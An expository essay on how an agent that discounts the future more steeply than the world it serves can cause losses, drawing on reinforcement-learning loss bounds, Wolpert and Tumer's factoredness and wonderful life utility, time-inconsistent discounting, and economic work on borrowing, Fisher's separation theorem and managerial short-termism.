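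With discount factors of 0.9 for the agent and 0.99 for the world, and a maximum reward of 1, the horizons are 10 and 100, and the limit on the world's loss is 90. Receiving the maximum reward in every period is worth 100 to the world, so the limit allows a loss of up to 90% of the possible value. As a share of the maximum, the limit is always 1 minus the ratio of the agent's horizon to the world's. Factors of 0.99 and 0.999 give horizons of 100 and 1,000, so the limit is again 90%.

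Jiang and colleagues use this expression as one of two terms in a larger bound. The other term accounts for errors in the model the agent estimates from data. That term grows with the agent's discount factor, so a lower factor can sometimes improve learning. We assume here that the agent's model is accurate, which makes the term zero.

### How nearly the limit is reached

Limits of this type are often far above the largest loss that can occur. Petrik and Scherrer call theirs "trivially tight", but they mean as a limit on the gap between the optimal values under the two discount factors, which can be much larger than the world's loss. Suppose only one plan is possible, and it gives a reward of 1 in every period. The plan is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 at a factor of 0.9, so the gap is 90, but the world loses nothing because the agent had no choice to make.

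Let the agent choose once, irreversibly, between two streams:

- Early: 1 in each of the first 7 periods, then nothing
- Late: nothing for the first 7 periods, then 1 in every period forever

The agent values the early stream at 10 × (1 − 0.9⁷) = 5.22 and the late one at 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78, so it takes the early one. At the world's discount rate, the early stream is worth 6.8 and the late one 93.2. The world loses 86.4 from the agent's choice, and the limit on this loss is 90.

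The first seven periods carry slightly more than half of the agent's total weight but less than 7% of the world's. A plant manager who discounted the future as the agent does would rather run the machines into the ground over seven years than spend those years building a plant that lasts forever.

The table repeats the calculation for agents with other discount factors, keeping the world's factor at 0.99. In each row, the early stream lasts just long enough for the agent to choose it.

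| Agent's factor | Agent's horizon | Limit on the loss | Length of the early stream | Loss from choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 98 | 1 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 7 | 86.4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 14 | 73.7 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 40.7 |

An agent with a factor of 0.5 is indifferent between 1 now and 1 in every later period. If it takes the immediate reward, the world loses the full 98, so 98 is the lowest possible limit for that factor. At 0.9 the limit of 90 is slightly too high. The world loses at most 87.2, which happens when the early stream gives 1 for six periods and the rewards in the seventh are adjusted until the agent is indifferent. A loss of 90 would require all three steps of the derivation to hold with equality. The world's plan would have to give the maximum in every period after the first, and the agent's plan would have to give nothing in those periods, but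 an agent with a factor of 0.9 would then choose the world's plan.

Even an agent with a discount factor of 0.98, whose discount rate is only about one percentage point above the world's, can make the world lose two fifths of the value it could have had. A loss this large requires a single decision that settles the whole future, which most decisions don't do.

### Why the loss is usually smaller

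Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, criticize the general limit as loose because it ignores how the process works. A sharper one comes from Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. As Lefebvre and Durand restate it, with the notation adapted here, the loss is at most

dκ(γ_W − γ_A) / ((1 − γ_W)(1 − γ_W(1 − d)))

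The number d measures the agent's influence over what happens next, as the largest amount of probability that a change of action can shift from some next states to others. If skipping the service raises the chance of a breakdown from 1% to 2%, and no other change of action shifts more probability, d is 0.01. The number κ is the largest difference in value between any two states, using the agent's weights and its best policy under them. It can't exceed R_max/(1 − γ_A), which is 10 in our example.

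With d = 1 and κ = 10, the formula gives 90, the same as the general limit. With d = 0.01, the agent can shift only one percentage point of probability at a time, but the limit is still 45 because the agent acts in every period and the small shifts add up over the world's horizon of 100 periods. If, in addition, no state is worth over 1 more than any other, the limit drops to 4.5.

When d = 0, the agent's actions affect only the immediate reward, so even an agent that ignores the future chooses the actions that are best for the world. Lefebvre and Durand mention recommender systems, where looking only at the next recommendation is reasonable if today's recommendation doesn't affect how later ones turn out. That condition may well fail if recommendations change what people like.

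They refine the limit by measuring d only in states where the agent's best action differs from the world's. Even great influence over the future does no harm where the agent and the world would use it in the same way. The refined limit is zero once γ_A is above the Blackwell factor, whereas the general limit stays positive until γ_A equals γ_W.

Infrequent rewards also reduce the loss, but mainly because they reduce the total value available. Petrik and Scherrer use this to obtain a smaller limit for Tetris, in which a player needs two and a half moves on average to clear a line. In a simple example where a reward of at most 1 can arrive only every tenth period, the limit falls from 90 to 8.9. But the best possible stream is then worth only 10.5 to the world, so the agent could still destroy up to 85% of the value.

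### When a single cost can be very large

All these limits scale with the largest possible reward. If rewards can be negative, R_max must be the difference between the best and worst rewards in a period, because adding the same constant to every period's reward makes them all nonnegative without changing any choice or loss. For a plant that can earn at most 1 a year but can suffer a breakdown costing 50, this difference is 51, and the general limit rises from 90 to 4,590.

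Without a limit on the size of a single cost, the loss has no limit either. For a benefit of 1 now, the agent will accept any cost after n periods up to 1/γ_Aⁿ. The world then loses almost

(γ_W/γ_A)ⁿ − 1

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, this is 1.6 at a delay of 10 periods, 116 at 50 periods, and about 13,800 at 100 periods.

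## Is it always misalignment when an agent enjoys now and pays later?

An agent can enjoy a benefit now and take a loss later without harming the world. Suppose the agent and the world both have a discount factor of 0.9, and an act brings a gain of 1 now and a loss of 1 in five periods. Today the act is worth 1 − 0.9⁵ = +0.41 to both. A utility measured from the next period onward leaves out the gain and includes the loss, which is then four periods away, so the act lowers it by 0.9⁴ = 0.66. The agent's later self is worse off, even though everyone uses the same discount factor and the act is a net gain for the world when valued today.

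Every gain-first change leaves some later self worse off, because only costs remain after the last benefit. A later self's loss is therefore poor evidence that the agent and the world disagree. Even a more patient world might approve of the act, which is worth +0.05 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the cost is 1.5 instead of 1, however, the two do disagree, because the act is worth +0.11 to the agent and −0.43 to the patient world.

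An agent can also be time-inconsistent, meaning that it abandons its own plan merely because time has passed. Suppose an agent gives the current period full weight and every later period a weight of one half. Someone offers it a gain of 1 next year, followed by a cost of 1.5 the year after. Both amounts get half weight now, so the offer is worth 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25 and the agent refuses. A year later, the gain gets full weight and the cost still gets half, so the same offer is worth 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.25 and the agent accepts. The reversal comes from the extra weight on the current period, which economists call present bias.

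### A formal test of alignment

Wolpert and Tumer test alignment by comparing histories. Let h be the history that follows from what the agent does at time 0, and h′ the history that would follow if it did something else. The two share the same past, and at time 0 everything except the agent is in the same state. From then on each history unfolds by the system's own laws, so others may react to what the agent did. Writing g for personal utility and G for world utility, the agent is factored if, for every alternative h′,

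sign of [g(h) − g(h′)] = sign of [G(h) − G(h′)]

The test leaves out the act's effects on other agents' personal utilities, so an aligned act can badly harm those agents. It also applies to one moment at a time, so if an agent has a separate personal utility for each date, an act can pass the test with today's utility and still lower next year's.

Wolpert and Tumer's Theorem 1 identifies the personal utilities that pass. An agent is factored at every possible history if and only if its personal utility has the form

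g(h) = Φ(the past, the others' states at time 0, G(h))

where Φ is some function that rises with G. A utility of this form passes because the agent's choice cannot alter the past or the others' states at time 0, so g can only move in the same direction as G. For the converse, suppose two of the agent's options give the same world utility. The difference in G is then zero, so the difference in g must be zero too. Once the past and the others' states are fixed, g can therefore depend on the history only through G, and it must rise with G or the signs would differ.

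A plant manager's personal utility could thus be 1% of the owners' utility minus a fee set last year, but it cannot give early profits more weight than the owners do. Suppose the manager's discount factor is 0.9 and the owners' is 0.99. An act that gains 1 now and loses about 1.05 in five periods leaves the owners indifferent but is worth +0.38 to the manager. If the manager can choose such an act, g takes two values at the same G, which Theorem 1 rules out for a factored agent.

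### Living extravagantly

Wolpert and Tumer illustrate how a person's utility today differs from their later utilities with an economy of one person and an environment. World utility is a steeply discounted sum of the rewards the person receives over a lifetime. On the natural reading of their formula, the personal utility for each date is the world utility with everything before that date replaced by a fixed value. They write that in such a case it may be appropriate for the person to "live extravagantly" at one time and "pay for it" later.

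Here the world utility is itself steeply discounted, so this is not a case of an impatient agent harming a patient world. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extravagance that adds 1 unit of utility now and subtracts 1 five periods later raises both world utility and today's personal utility, so it is aligned. Only the personal utilities for later dates fall, and an exponential discounter has no reason to change plans because of that.

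An agent can be perfectly aligned with a world utility that is a bad guide to how anyone should live. Someone might reasonably object that the person at sixty matters as much as the person at thirty, and that nobody should judge a life by a steeply discounted sum. That is an objection to the world utility, and it does not make the agent misaligned.

The result changes if the world's discount factor is 0.99 and the person's stays at 0.9. An extravagance that costs 1.5 in five periods then raises personal utility but lowers world utility, so factoredness fails. The two utilities still move in the same direction when the cost is much smaller or much larger, but factoredness requires this for every alternative open to the agent.

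### When an agent disagrees with itself

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz analysed time inconsistency in agents that discount a reward based only on how far away it is. As Lattimore and Hutter summarize his result, only exponential discounting guarantees that such an agent will keep to its plans.

Many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks, according to a 1994 paper by Green, Fristoe and Myerson that Lattimore and Hutter cite. An exponential discounter would choose the same way both times, because the extra wait is three weeks in each case. Present bias can explain the reversal, but it would have to be strong. People who value money in proportion to its amount and have no other reason to discount would take the $20 only if they gave later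 periods less than 0.4 times the weight of the present. The agent with a weight of one half would wait for the $50.

Lattimore and Hutter generalize Strotz's result to agents whose weights may change with age in any way. Let dᵏₜ be the weight that the agent gives to period t when it is in period k. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

dᵏₜ = αₖ d¹ₜ for every period t from k onwards

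The agent's weights on the remaining future must stay proportional to its original weights. The proof treats the agent's younger and older selves as two parties and uses the fact that any two parties whose weights are not proportional will disagree about some trade.

Strotz's result follows because, if weights depend only on delay, moving forward one period shifts the list of weights by one place. The shifted list is proportional to the original only if each weight is the same fraction of the one before, which is exponential discounting.

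Other kinds of discounting can be consistent if the weights are attached to calendar dates. A manager who will leave in year five and ignores everything afterwards keeps the same cutoff date every year, and so never changes plans. An agent that gives period t a weight of 1/t² is also consistent, although it grows more patient over time. In period 10 it values a reward one period later at 0.83 of an immediate one, and in period 100 at 0.98.

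Consistency does not make an agent aligned, since the departing manager will skip the service as planned. But an agent that is aligned at every age must be consistent, at least if every reward stream is possible and the world's weights are fixed, because its weights at each age would be proportional to the world's and therefore to one another. So an inconsistent agent must disagree with the world about some trade at some age. For example, the agent with a weight of one half disagrees with an undiscounted world only about acts that affect the present.

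This disagreement need not lower world utility, because the agent may never face the trade in question. Since designers need to rank whole histories before they start work, Wolpert and Tumer don't let world utility vary with the date, but they do let an agent's personal utility vary. An agent whose goals keep shifting may become "confused", but they don't consider this unacceptable in itself and think it might even help the system as a whole.

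Inconsistency can do more damage than impatience. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that may collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is 1/2 in the first period, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and so on. The agent values the current period and the next one equally and ignores everything after that. In the first period it waits for the 2/3, in the second it waits for the 3/4, and it keeps waiting in every later period, so it never collects anything.

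An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would collect 3/4 in the third period, as it had planned from the start. If the world's factor is 0.99, the best time to collect is the ninth or tenth period, which are equally good. Discounted at the world's factor, the best plan is worth 0.83 and the impatient agent's plan is worth 0.74. The inconsistent agent's behaviour is worth nothing because, although it looks only one period ahead, it waits too long.

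The agent does better if it knows it will change its mind. Lattimore and Hutter treat its future selves as players in a game, each choosing one action. The game has two stable outcomes. In one, the agent takes 1/2 at once because it expects its next self to wait. In the other, it waits a period and takes 2/3. They prove that a stable plan always exists under their assumptions but need not be unique, which they consider another reason to prefer consistent discounting.

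In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), David Laibson applied the idea of a series of selves to consumers with present bias. Savings that are hard to withdraw can help such a consumer because they make it harder for a later self to undo an earlier self's plan. Lattimore and Hutter's example of such a commitment is a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning, knowing they will be tempted in the evening.

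An agent's willingness to pay for commitment helps distinguish inconsistent discounting from steep but consistent discounting. The agent that refuses, in advance, a gain of 1 followed by a cost of 1.5 would pay up to 0.25 at that point to have the offer withdrawn. A manager with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would pay nothing to stop a later self from skipping the service, because both selves want to skip it. The owners therefore cannot rely on that manager to welcome a binding maintenance contract, even a free one.

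Slight inconsistency does little harm to an agent's own plans. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, measured by the agent's original weights, by adding up how much its weights change from each period to the next. Suppose a program has a discount factor of 0.9 but can calculate only 50 periods ahead. Its horizon moves forward every period, which makes it inconsistent, but with rewards between 0 and 1 it loses at most about 0.06 out of a possible 10. The bound does not limit any harm the original plan would do to the rest of the world.

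### A payoff that includes later effects

A designer can align every agent in a system by giving each one the world utility as its goal. In a large system, however, what one agent does makes little difference to the total, and a learning program can hardly tell which of its acts helped. Wolpert and Tumer's alternative is the wonderful life utility, which they name after the Frank Capra film:

wonderful life utility = G(h) − G(h with the agent's effects clamped)

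Clamping a part of the history means overwriting it with a fixed value, usually zero. The agent's effect set contains everything that would change, at any later time and in any other agent, if the agent acted differently at time 0. The second term is calculated with all of this clamped, so it is the same whatever the agent does. Subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of the agent's options and, by Theorem 1, the agent is factored. It also removes much of the variation that other agents cause, which makes the agent's own influence easier to detect.

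The utility stays aligned over time only if the effect set includes late effects. Suppose skipping a service saves 1 now but causes a breakdown ten periods later that costs 2, and the world's discount factor is 0.99. If the designer clamps both the saving and the breakdown to zero, the second term is zero and skipping scores −0.81, the same as in world utility. If the designer clamps only the saving, the breakdown remains in the clamped history and the second term is −1.81. The breakdown then cancels out, and skipping scores −0.81 + 1.81 = +1, which is the value of the saving alone.

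Clamping too much is safer than clamping too little, since Wolpert and Tumer prove that clamping any set that contains the whole effect set preserves alignment. The clamped history doesn't have to be one that could happen. A designer therefore has to know what the agent affects, but doesn't have to work out how the system would have developed without it.

*COSAC* (2026) applies similar reasoning to teams whose members act in turn. Later members may respond to what an earlier one does, so the method subtracts a baseline that depends only on actions taken before the agent's turn. The agent can no longer influence those actions, so its payoff ranks its options in the same order as the team's reward.

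An agent that considers its effects on everyone can still make things worse over time if it considers only today's effects. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* (Tumer and Wolpert, 1999) shows this with routers, which direct packets of data through a network. In its model, a router sends one packet per period down one of two links, and each link's cost rises with the number of packets it has carried recently. Always choosing the link with the lower current cost can raise the average cost over time, even when no other router is involved.

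For example, suppose link A's delay is twice its share of recent packets, and link B's delay is 1 plus its own share. A router that always picks the faster link ends up sending about two thirds of its packets through A, at which point both links have a delay of about 1.33. Splitting the packets evenly would lower the average delay to 1.25. But at an even split, A's delay is 1 and B's is 1.5, so a router that minimizes only the current packet's delay would choose A and increase the delay for later packets.

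### Experiments with the wonderful life utility

An early test simulated a bar that is enjoyable only when it is neither empty nor crowded. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) used 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights every week. Each night was most valuable with six visitors. When visitors shared a night's value equally, the agents spread out over the week and crowded every night. In a typical run, the total value after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with equal shares, 6.01 when each agent was rewarded with the whole week's total, and 13.05 with wonderful life rewards.

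The last figure was the best possible. The agents reached it by having six attend on each of six nights while the remaining 132 crowded into the seventh, an extreme example of how an aligned system can leave some of its members badly off. Agents rewarded with the weekly total also found an optimal arrangement eventually, but took more than 30 times as long.

The bar is a weak test of alignment over time, because an agent's choice affects others only through that week's attendance. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) used a task in which agents may have to cross poor ground to reach something valuable. In one version, 40 simulated rovers made 20 moves each on a 20-by-20 grid. Some squares held a token worth between 0 and 1, and the first rover to reach a token removed it. World utility was the total value of the tokens collected.

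In a layout with the most valuable tokens in one corner, rovers that learned from their own collections all headed for that corner. Together they collected less than rovers that moved at random. Rovers that learned from the team's total did slightly better but improved slowly, and they fell further behind as the number of rovers grew. Wonderful life payoffs worked well when the clamped term removed the rover, and came close to the optimum when the clamped term replaced the rover's move with an average of the available moves.

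Tumer and Agogino designed the layouts themselves and describe the corner layout as the most unnatural. Selfish rovers did better in a layout with a ridge of moderately valuable tokens, because they picked up useful tokens even while chasing the same prize. The wonderful life payoffs also did well when the experimenters placed the tokens at random, so their advantage did not depend on one contrived map.

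The experiments do not show what happens when an agent discounts more steeply than the world, because every payoff was an undiscounted sum over the episode. A smaller example that Tumer and Agogino analyse by hand allows a rough answer. Two agents have two moves each, and there are two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 1 is heading for the 10 and will arrive on its second move. Agent 2 can go left and take the 10 on its first move, or go right and reach the 5 on its second. The total is 10 if agent 2 goes left and 15 if right.

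A selfish agent 2 goes left. With the wonderful life payoff, going left brings +10 on the first move and −10 on the second, when agent 1 would have collected the token anyway. Going right brings 5, so an agent that doesn't discount goes right. Here the aligned payoff for going left is itself a gain now and a loss later.

Suppose agent 2 discounts the second move by a factor γ. Going left is then worth 10 − 10γ and going right is worth 5γ, so it goes left whenever γ is below 2/3. A world with the same factor would value the two outcomes at 10 and 15γ, so it would also prefer left whenever γ is below 2/3. But if the world does not discount and agent 2 has a factor of 0.5, the agent still goes left, because left is worth 5 to it and right only 2.5. The world then ends up with 10 instead of 15. Agent 2's payoff includes the full loss from taking the token, but the loss comes one move later, so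 the agent gives it only half weight.

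## How far is this like borrowing?

A loan is the most familiar gain-first change, and a small one shows what impatience costs by a patient standard. Suppose a person earns 100 in each of two periods and can borrow without interest. The reward in each period is the natural logarithm of that period's consumption, so an extra unit matters less to someone who already consumes a lot. With a discount factor of γ, the person chooses consumption c₀ and c₁ to maximize

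ln c₀ + γ ln c₁, where c₀ + c₁ = 200

The best plan for an agent with discount factor γ is to consume 200/(1 + γ) in the first period and the rest in the second. A patient judge with a factor of 1 would want 100 in both. An agent with a factor of 0.6 borrows 25, so it consumes 125 in the first period and 75 in the second.

The loan raises the first reward by 0.223 and lowers the second by 0.288. The agent gives the second change a weight of 0.6 and counts a gain of about 0.05, while the judge counts a loss of 0.065. The judge would be just as happy with consumption of √(125 × 75) = 96.8 in both periods, so the loan is as bad as giving up 3.2% of consumption in each period.

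The loss is small because the judge values an extra unit equally in either period when consumption is 100 in both, so borrowing the first few units does almost no harm. The loss from a loan of 5 would be only 0.1% of consumption, and it grows roughly with the square of the loan.

A ban on borrowing would hold the agent to the judge's favourite plan of 100 and 100, but only because income already arrives in that pattern. If income were 50 and then 150, the agent would still borrow to consume 125 and then 75, with the same loss of 3.2%. Under a ban it would have to consume 50 and then 150, which the judge considers as bad as losing 13.4% of consumption in both periods. A borrowing limit of 50 would lead it to consume 100 in each period, but whoever sets the limit has to know the agent's income in both periods.

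### The same impatience over many periods

Suppose an agent consumes slightly less today, lends the money at an interest rate r and consumes the proceeds in the next period. If its plan is already the best one, neither this change nor its reverse can raise its utility. This gives the Euler equation:

u′(cₜ) = γ(1 + r) u′(cₜ₊₁)

Here u′ is marginal utility, the extra reward from one more unit of consumption, and 1 + r is gross interest, the amount that a loan of 1 returns a period later. With logarithmic rewards, marginal utility is 1/c, so the equation becomes

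cₜ₊₁ = γ(1 + r) cₜ

Consumption falls steadily when γ(1 + r) is below 1. In the two-period loan this product was 0.6, so consumption fell from 125 to 75. The interest rate matters as much as impatience. At 15% interest, even an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would save, because the product would be above 1.

Now let income be 100 in every period forever, and set the interest rate at 1.01%, so that a person with a discount factor of 0.99 would neither borrow nor save. All that income is worth 10,000 in period 0. An agent with a factor of 0.9 and logarithmic rewards spends a tenth of its remaining wealth each period, so it consumes 1,000 in period 0, and its consumption then falls by 9% each period. From period 25, it consumes less than its income. In period 50, it consumes 8.5 and pays the other 91.5 to its lenders.

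A judge with a discount factor of 0.99 would consider this plan as bad as living on 0.08 per period instead of 100. The figure is so extreme largely because logarithmic utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The plan also requires lenders who accept a claim on nearly all of someone's income forever, and few would. Still, the two-period loan is a poor guide to how much harm a long series of such loans can do.

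### What a lender agrees to

In the two-period example, the lender hands over 25 and gets 25 back. This fits what Fisher's *The Theory of Interest* (1930) calls the principle of repayment, by which whatever a loan adds to a person's income in some periods must equal, in present value, what it takes away in others. The lender consents and is repaid, so any harm falls on the borrower's later self.

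A plant manager who skips a service also produces early gains and later costs, but the owners have lent nothing. Nobody asked them, and the manager will not repay them. Programmers similarly call the repair work left by hurried code "technical debt", although the people who later have to do it never agreed to a loan.

Requiring consent would stop many harmful acts, because the manager would have to pay to get it. In the earlier example, skipping the service saved 1, and the owners valued the loss from the later breakdown at 1.81 today. They would want at least 1.81 to agree, but the manager could offer only the 1 saved, so there would be no deal.

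Because the owners did not consent to the skipped service, they can object to it without any opinion about how patient the manager should be. Someone who objects to the agent's loan, by contrast, is claiming to know better than the agent how to spread consumption over the agent's own life.

### When impatience does not change the investments

Borrowing changes how much an impatient agent values later money. Once the agent with a factor of 0.6 consumes 125 and then 75, an extra unit in either period adds 0.008 to its utility (1/125 for the first period, 0.6/75 for the second). The agent would now accept any investment that returned more than it cost, just as the judge would at 100 and 100. Fisher argues more generally that people borrow or lend until, at the margin, everyone's impatience equals the market rate of interest.

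Fisher's example is a landowner who can use the land in one of three ways. A farm brings $450 every year forever. A forest brings nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, and $500 every year after that. A mine brings $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it is exhausted after ten years. The first three columns of figures below are Fisher's present values, and the last applies the same method to an owner with a discount factor of 0.9.

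| Use of the land | At 5% | At 4.5% | At 4% | At 11.1% (factor 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,250 | $4,050 |
| Forest | $8,820 | $9,920 | $11,300 | $3,430 |
| Mine | $9,110 | $9,280 | $9,450 | $7,450 |

If the impatient owner cannot borrow and adds up discounted income, she chooses the mine. But if anyone can borrow, lend or sell at 4%, the forest has a market value of $11,300 today and the mine $9,450, so she plants trees and borrows against them. A patient owner also plants trees, and the two differ only in when they spend the money.

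Fisher works through the opposite case, in which the market rate is 5% and the owner would like a steady income. The farm provides one, but the owner should still dig the mine and lend out $1,544.50 of the first year's $2,000. With similar adjustments in later years, this gives $455.50 a year forever, or $5.50 more than the farm.

Economists call this result Fisher's separation theorem. HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* divides it into two claims, that a firm's investments do not depend on its owner's preferences and that they do not depend on how the firm finances them. The name comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. His 1970 textbook, quoted by Econlib, assumes "perfect competition and complete markets". Under perfect competition, nobody is large enough to influence the interest rate. Complete markets let people buy or sell a claim on income at any date. Fisher also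 assumed that income streams are certain and that everyone can borrow any amount at the same rate, and he admitted that this was a "violent" simplification.

### Claims that the agent cannot sell

The theorem changes the lesson of the fishery, where the owner could take 100 at once or 5 a year. A buyer who discounts at 1% would pay up to 500 for the living stock, so an owner who discounts at 10% would much rather sell it than wipe it out. Impatience therefore destroys the stock only if the owner cannot find such a buyer or convince one that the fish are there.

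When an owner has no buyer or lender, their own discount rate determines what happens. Fisher says that a person cut off from a free loan market may or may not choose the income stream with the highest present value. He mentions "land poor" people, such as the owner of a young forest who can't "mortgage the future" and has to give up part of the forest or starve. The plant manager is in a similar position, because managers can rarely sell a claim on next decade's bonuses to someone more patient.

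Access to credit does not change the choice of a manager who will not bear the cost at all. Loans only shift the manager's own income over time, and a breakdown after the manager leaves does not reduce that income. Even a manager with perfect credit and a discount factor of 1 would gain by skipping the service. This case fails the condition that whoever chooses an income stream also bears its losses.

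A tradable share in the plant could fix both failures. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* notes that in an ideal stock market, even shareholders who plan to sell soon benefit from a long-term investment, because they needn't hold the stock until the investment pays off. A departing manager with shares would want the machine in good condition for the same reason a homeowner repairs the roof before selling. This works only if buyers can tell whether someone has serviced the machine.

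Perfect markets would not guarantee the world's preferred outcome either. Under the theorem, investments follow the market rate of interest, which may differ from the world's discount rate. If the market rate were 10%, the living fish stock would sell for only 50. Even a very patient owner would catch all the fish, sell them for 100 and lend out the money, earning 10 a year instead of 5.

### Gains from being differently patient

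Different discount factors can also benefit both sides. Suppose the agent with a factor of 0.6 can borrow only from a patient person with a factor of 1, and each earns 100 in both periods. At an interest rate of 28.6%, the agent wants to borrow as much as the other person wants to lend. The agent borrows 11.1 and repays 14.3. By their own discount factors, each gains as much as they would from consuming 0.8% more in both periods. If they were equally patient, they would have no reason to trade. Someone who applied a factor of 1 to the borrower's life would still see a loss, equivalent to the borrower consuming 2.4% less in both periods.

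*Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that similar gains exist when two players play the same game repeatedly. Players with the same discount factor can achieve only the average payoffs they would get by mixing the outcomes of a single round, but those with different factors can usually do better by trading early payoffs for later ones.

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested this with a simple game. If two players coordinate, one gets 6 points and the other gets 1, and they choose who gets the 6. Otherwise, both get nothing. With equal discount factors, their average payoffs add up to at most 7. Now suppose one player has a discount factor of 0.3 and the other 0.9. If the impatient player gets the 6 for two rounds and the patient player gets it forever after, their discounted averages are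 5.55 and 5.05. Taking turns, with the impatient player first, would give them only 4.85 and 3.37.

The experimenters created these discount factors by ending each player's part in the game at random, with a 30% or 90% chance of continuing after each round. When one player had a factor of 0.3 and the other 0.9, 93% of pairs made this kind of trade in the later games. Most of these pairs gave the impatient player three early rounds instead of two, which is almost as efficient. When both players had a factor of 0.9, 91% of pairs took turns.

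The participants could chat before each game and agree on a plan, and the plan was easy to keep. Once the impatient player has received the early 6s, refusing to coordinate would reduce that player's payoff from 1 to 0, so repaying is in the player's own interest. The experiment is good evidence that people recognize they can gain from differences in patience, but it provides little evidence about borrowers who would do better by not repaying.

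Lehrer and Pauzner also prove that players cannot sustain some mutually beneficial plans, however patient they are. An example from Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (2019) shows why. If both players cooperate, each gets 5. If only player 1 cheats, player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 0. If only player 2 cheats, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 7. If both cheat, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 2.

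Suppose player 1 has a discount factor of 0.5 and player 2 has one of 0.9. They could agree that player 1 will cheat alone for two rounds and player 2 will cheat alone from then on. Their average payoffs would be 6.75 and 5.67, so both would prefer this to cooperating forever. But from the third round onwards player 1 would get 0, while cheating guarantees at least 4. So player 1 will stop repaying, and player 2, foreseeing this, will refuse to start. Making player 1 more patient would not help, because all of player 1's remaining payoffs in the plan are 0.

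According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, Lehrer and Pauzner considered whether the players could borrow from a bank instead of trading with each other, and replied that people in different financial positions may face different interest rates. Different rates would also undermine Fisher's separation. A landowner who could borrow at 4% would plant the forest, while a neighbour who had to pay 5% would dig a mine on identical land.

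### The patient end up with the capital

Trade between patient and impatient people can leave the impatient poor in the long run. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for an economy in which households earn wages and may own capital but cannot borrow. In that economy's only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

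The result follows from the Euler equation. The most patient household's consumption stays constant only if its discount factor times the gross interest rate equals 1. If its factor is 0.99, capital has to earn about 1% after wear and tear. At that return, the product for a household with a factor of 0.9 is only 0.91, so it prefers to consume more now and less later. It sells capital until it has none left, and the ban on borrowing then stops it from spending its future wages as well.

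Without that ban, impatient households do even worse. Mitra and Sorger (2013) recount in *On Ramsey's conjecture* a 1982 result by Truman Bewley that, with complete markets, every household except the most patient consumes nothing after a finite time. The most patient household then receives the others' wages as repayment.

Whether an economy reaches Becker's steady state depends on how the model treats time. If time advances in separate periods, as it did in his model, the economy may cycle endlessly, and impatient households may keep some capital indefinitely. Mitra and Sorger prove that if time is continuous, as Ramsey assumed, the most patient household always owns all the capital from some date onwards. They also prove that the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other feasible path would give more total consumption at some times without giving less at others. Efficiency in this sense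 does not depend on how households share that consumption.

These models suggest that markets might limit the damage an impatient investor can do, because impatient people sell their capital to patient ones, who then decide how to use it. The plant manager does not own the plant, so skipping services does not transfer control to anyone more patient. The higher profits may help the manager keep the job. An impatient manager can therefore keep control of assets for longer than an impatient owner can. The same concern arises with governments that borrow on behalf of their citizens.

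### Deferring costs without impatience

Managers may push costs into the future even if they discount no more steeply than their shareholders. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models managers who discount at the market rate and care about both long-run earnings and today's share price. They can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for example by spending less on looking after customers. The terms get worse the more they borrow, and investors cannot see the borrowing.

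Suppose the managers sell a share s of their stock this year and keep the rest. Investors treat high earnings as a sign of more to come, so an extra 1 of earnings raises their forecast for every later year by a. At a discount rate of r, this raises the value of the stock by a/r. The managers gain the extra 1 and s × a/r from the stock they sell, and they bear next year's cost only on the stock they keep. They go on borrowing until the next unit costs

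(1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + sa/r)

in next year's earnings. With a discount rate of 10%, a tenth of the stock for sale and a = 0.3, this is 1.59. The managers give up 1.59 next year to report an extra 1 now, although they would need only 1.10 next year to make up for losing 1 today. If they sold no stock, they would never accept worse terms than 1.10.

An observer who ignored the share price would infer a discount factor of 1/1.59 = 0.63, when the true factor is 0.91. So a manager who defers costs may look much more impatient than they are, as may the surveyed executives who said they would cut spending to meet an earnings target.

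Investors expect managers to inflate earnings and subtract the expected amount when they value the stock, so the inflation doesn't mislead them. Managers inflate earnings anyway, because if one firm reported honestly, investors would still subtract the usual amount and undervalue it. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer honest reporting but cannot sustain it.

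This makes short-sighted management hard to detect from share prices. McConnell and Muscarella found in 1985 that stock prices usually rise when firms announce more investment, and Michael Jensen concluded that managers had no reason to invest too little. Stein replies that if managers accept only projects with very high returns, investors will see the announcement of one as especially good news.

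The kind of spending managers cut is more informative. In Stein's model, they have reason to cut spending that looks like an ordinary running cost, but not a new factory, which investors can see. Impatient managers would cut both. If a firm published a reliable record of each machine's services, skipping one would immediately lower the share price by the present value of the coming breakdown. That should stop Stein's managers from skipping services, but it would not stop an impatient manager who held no stock.

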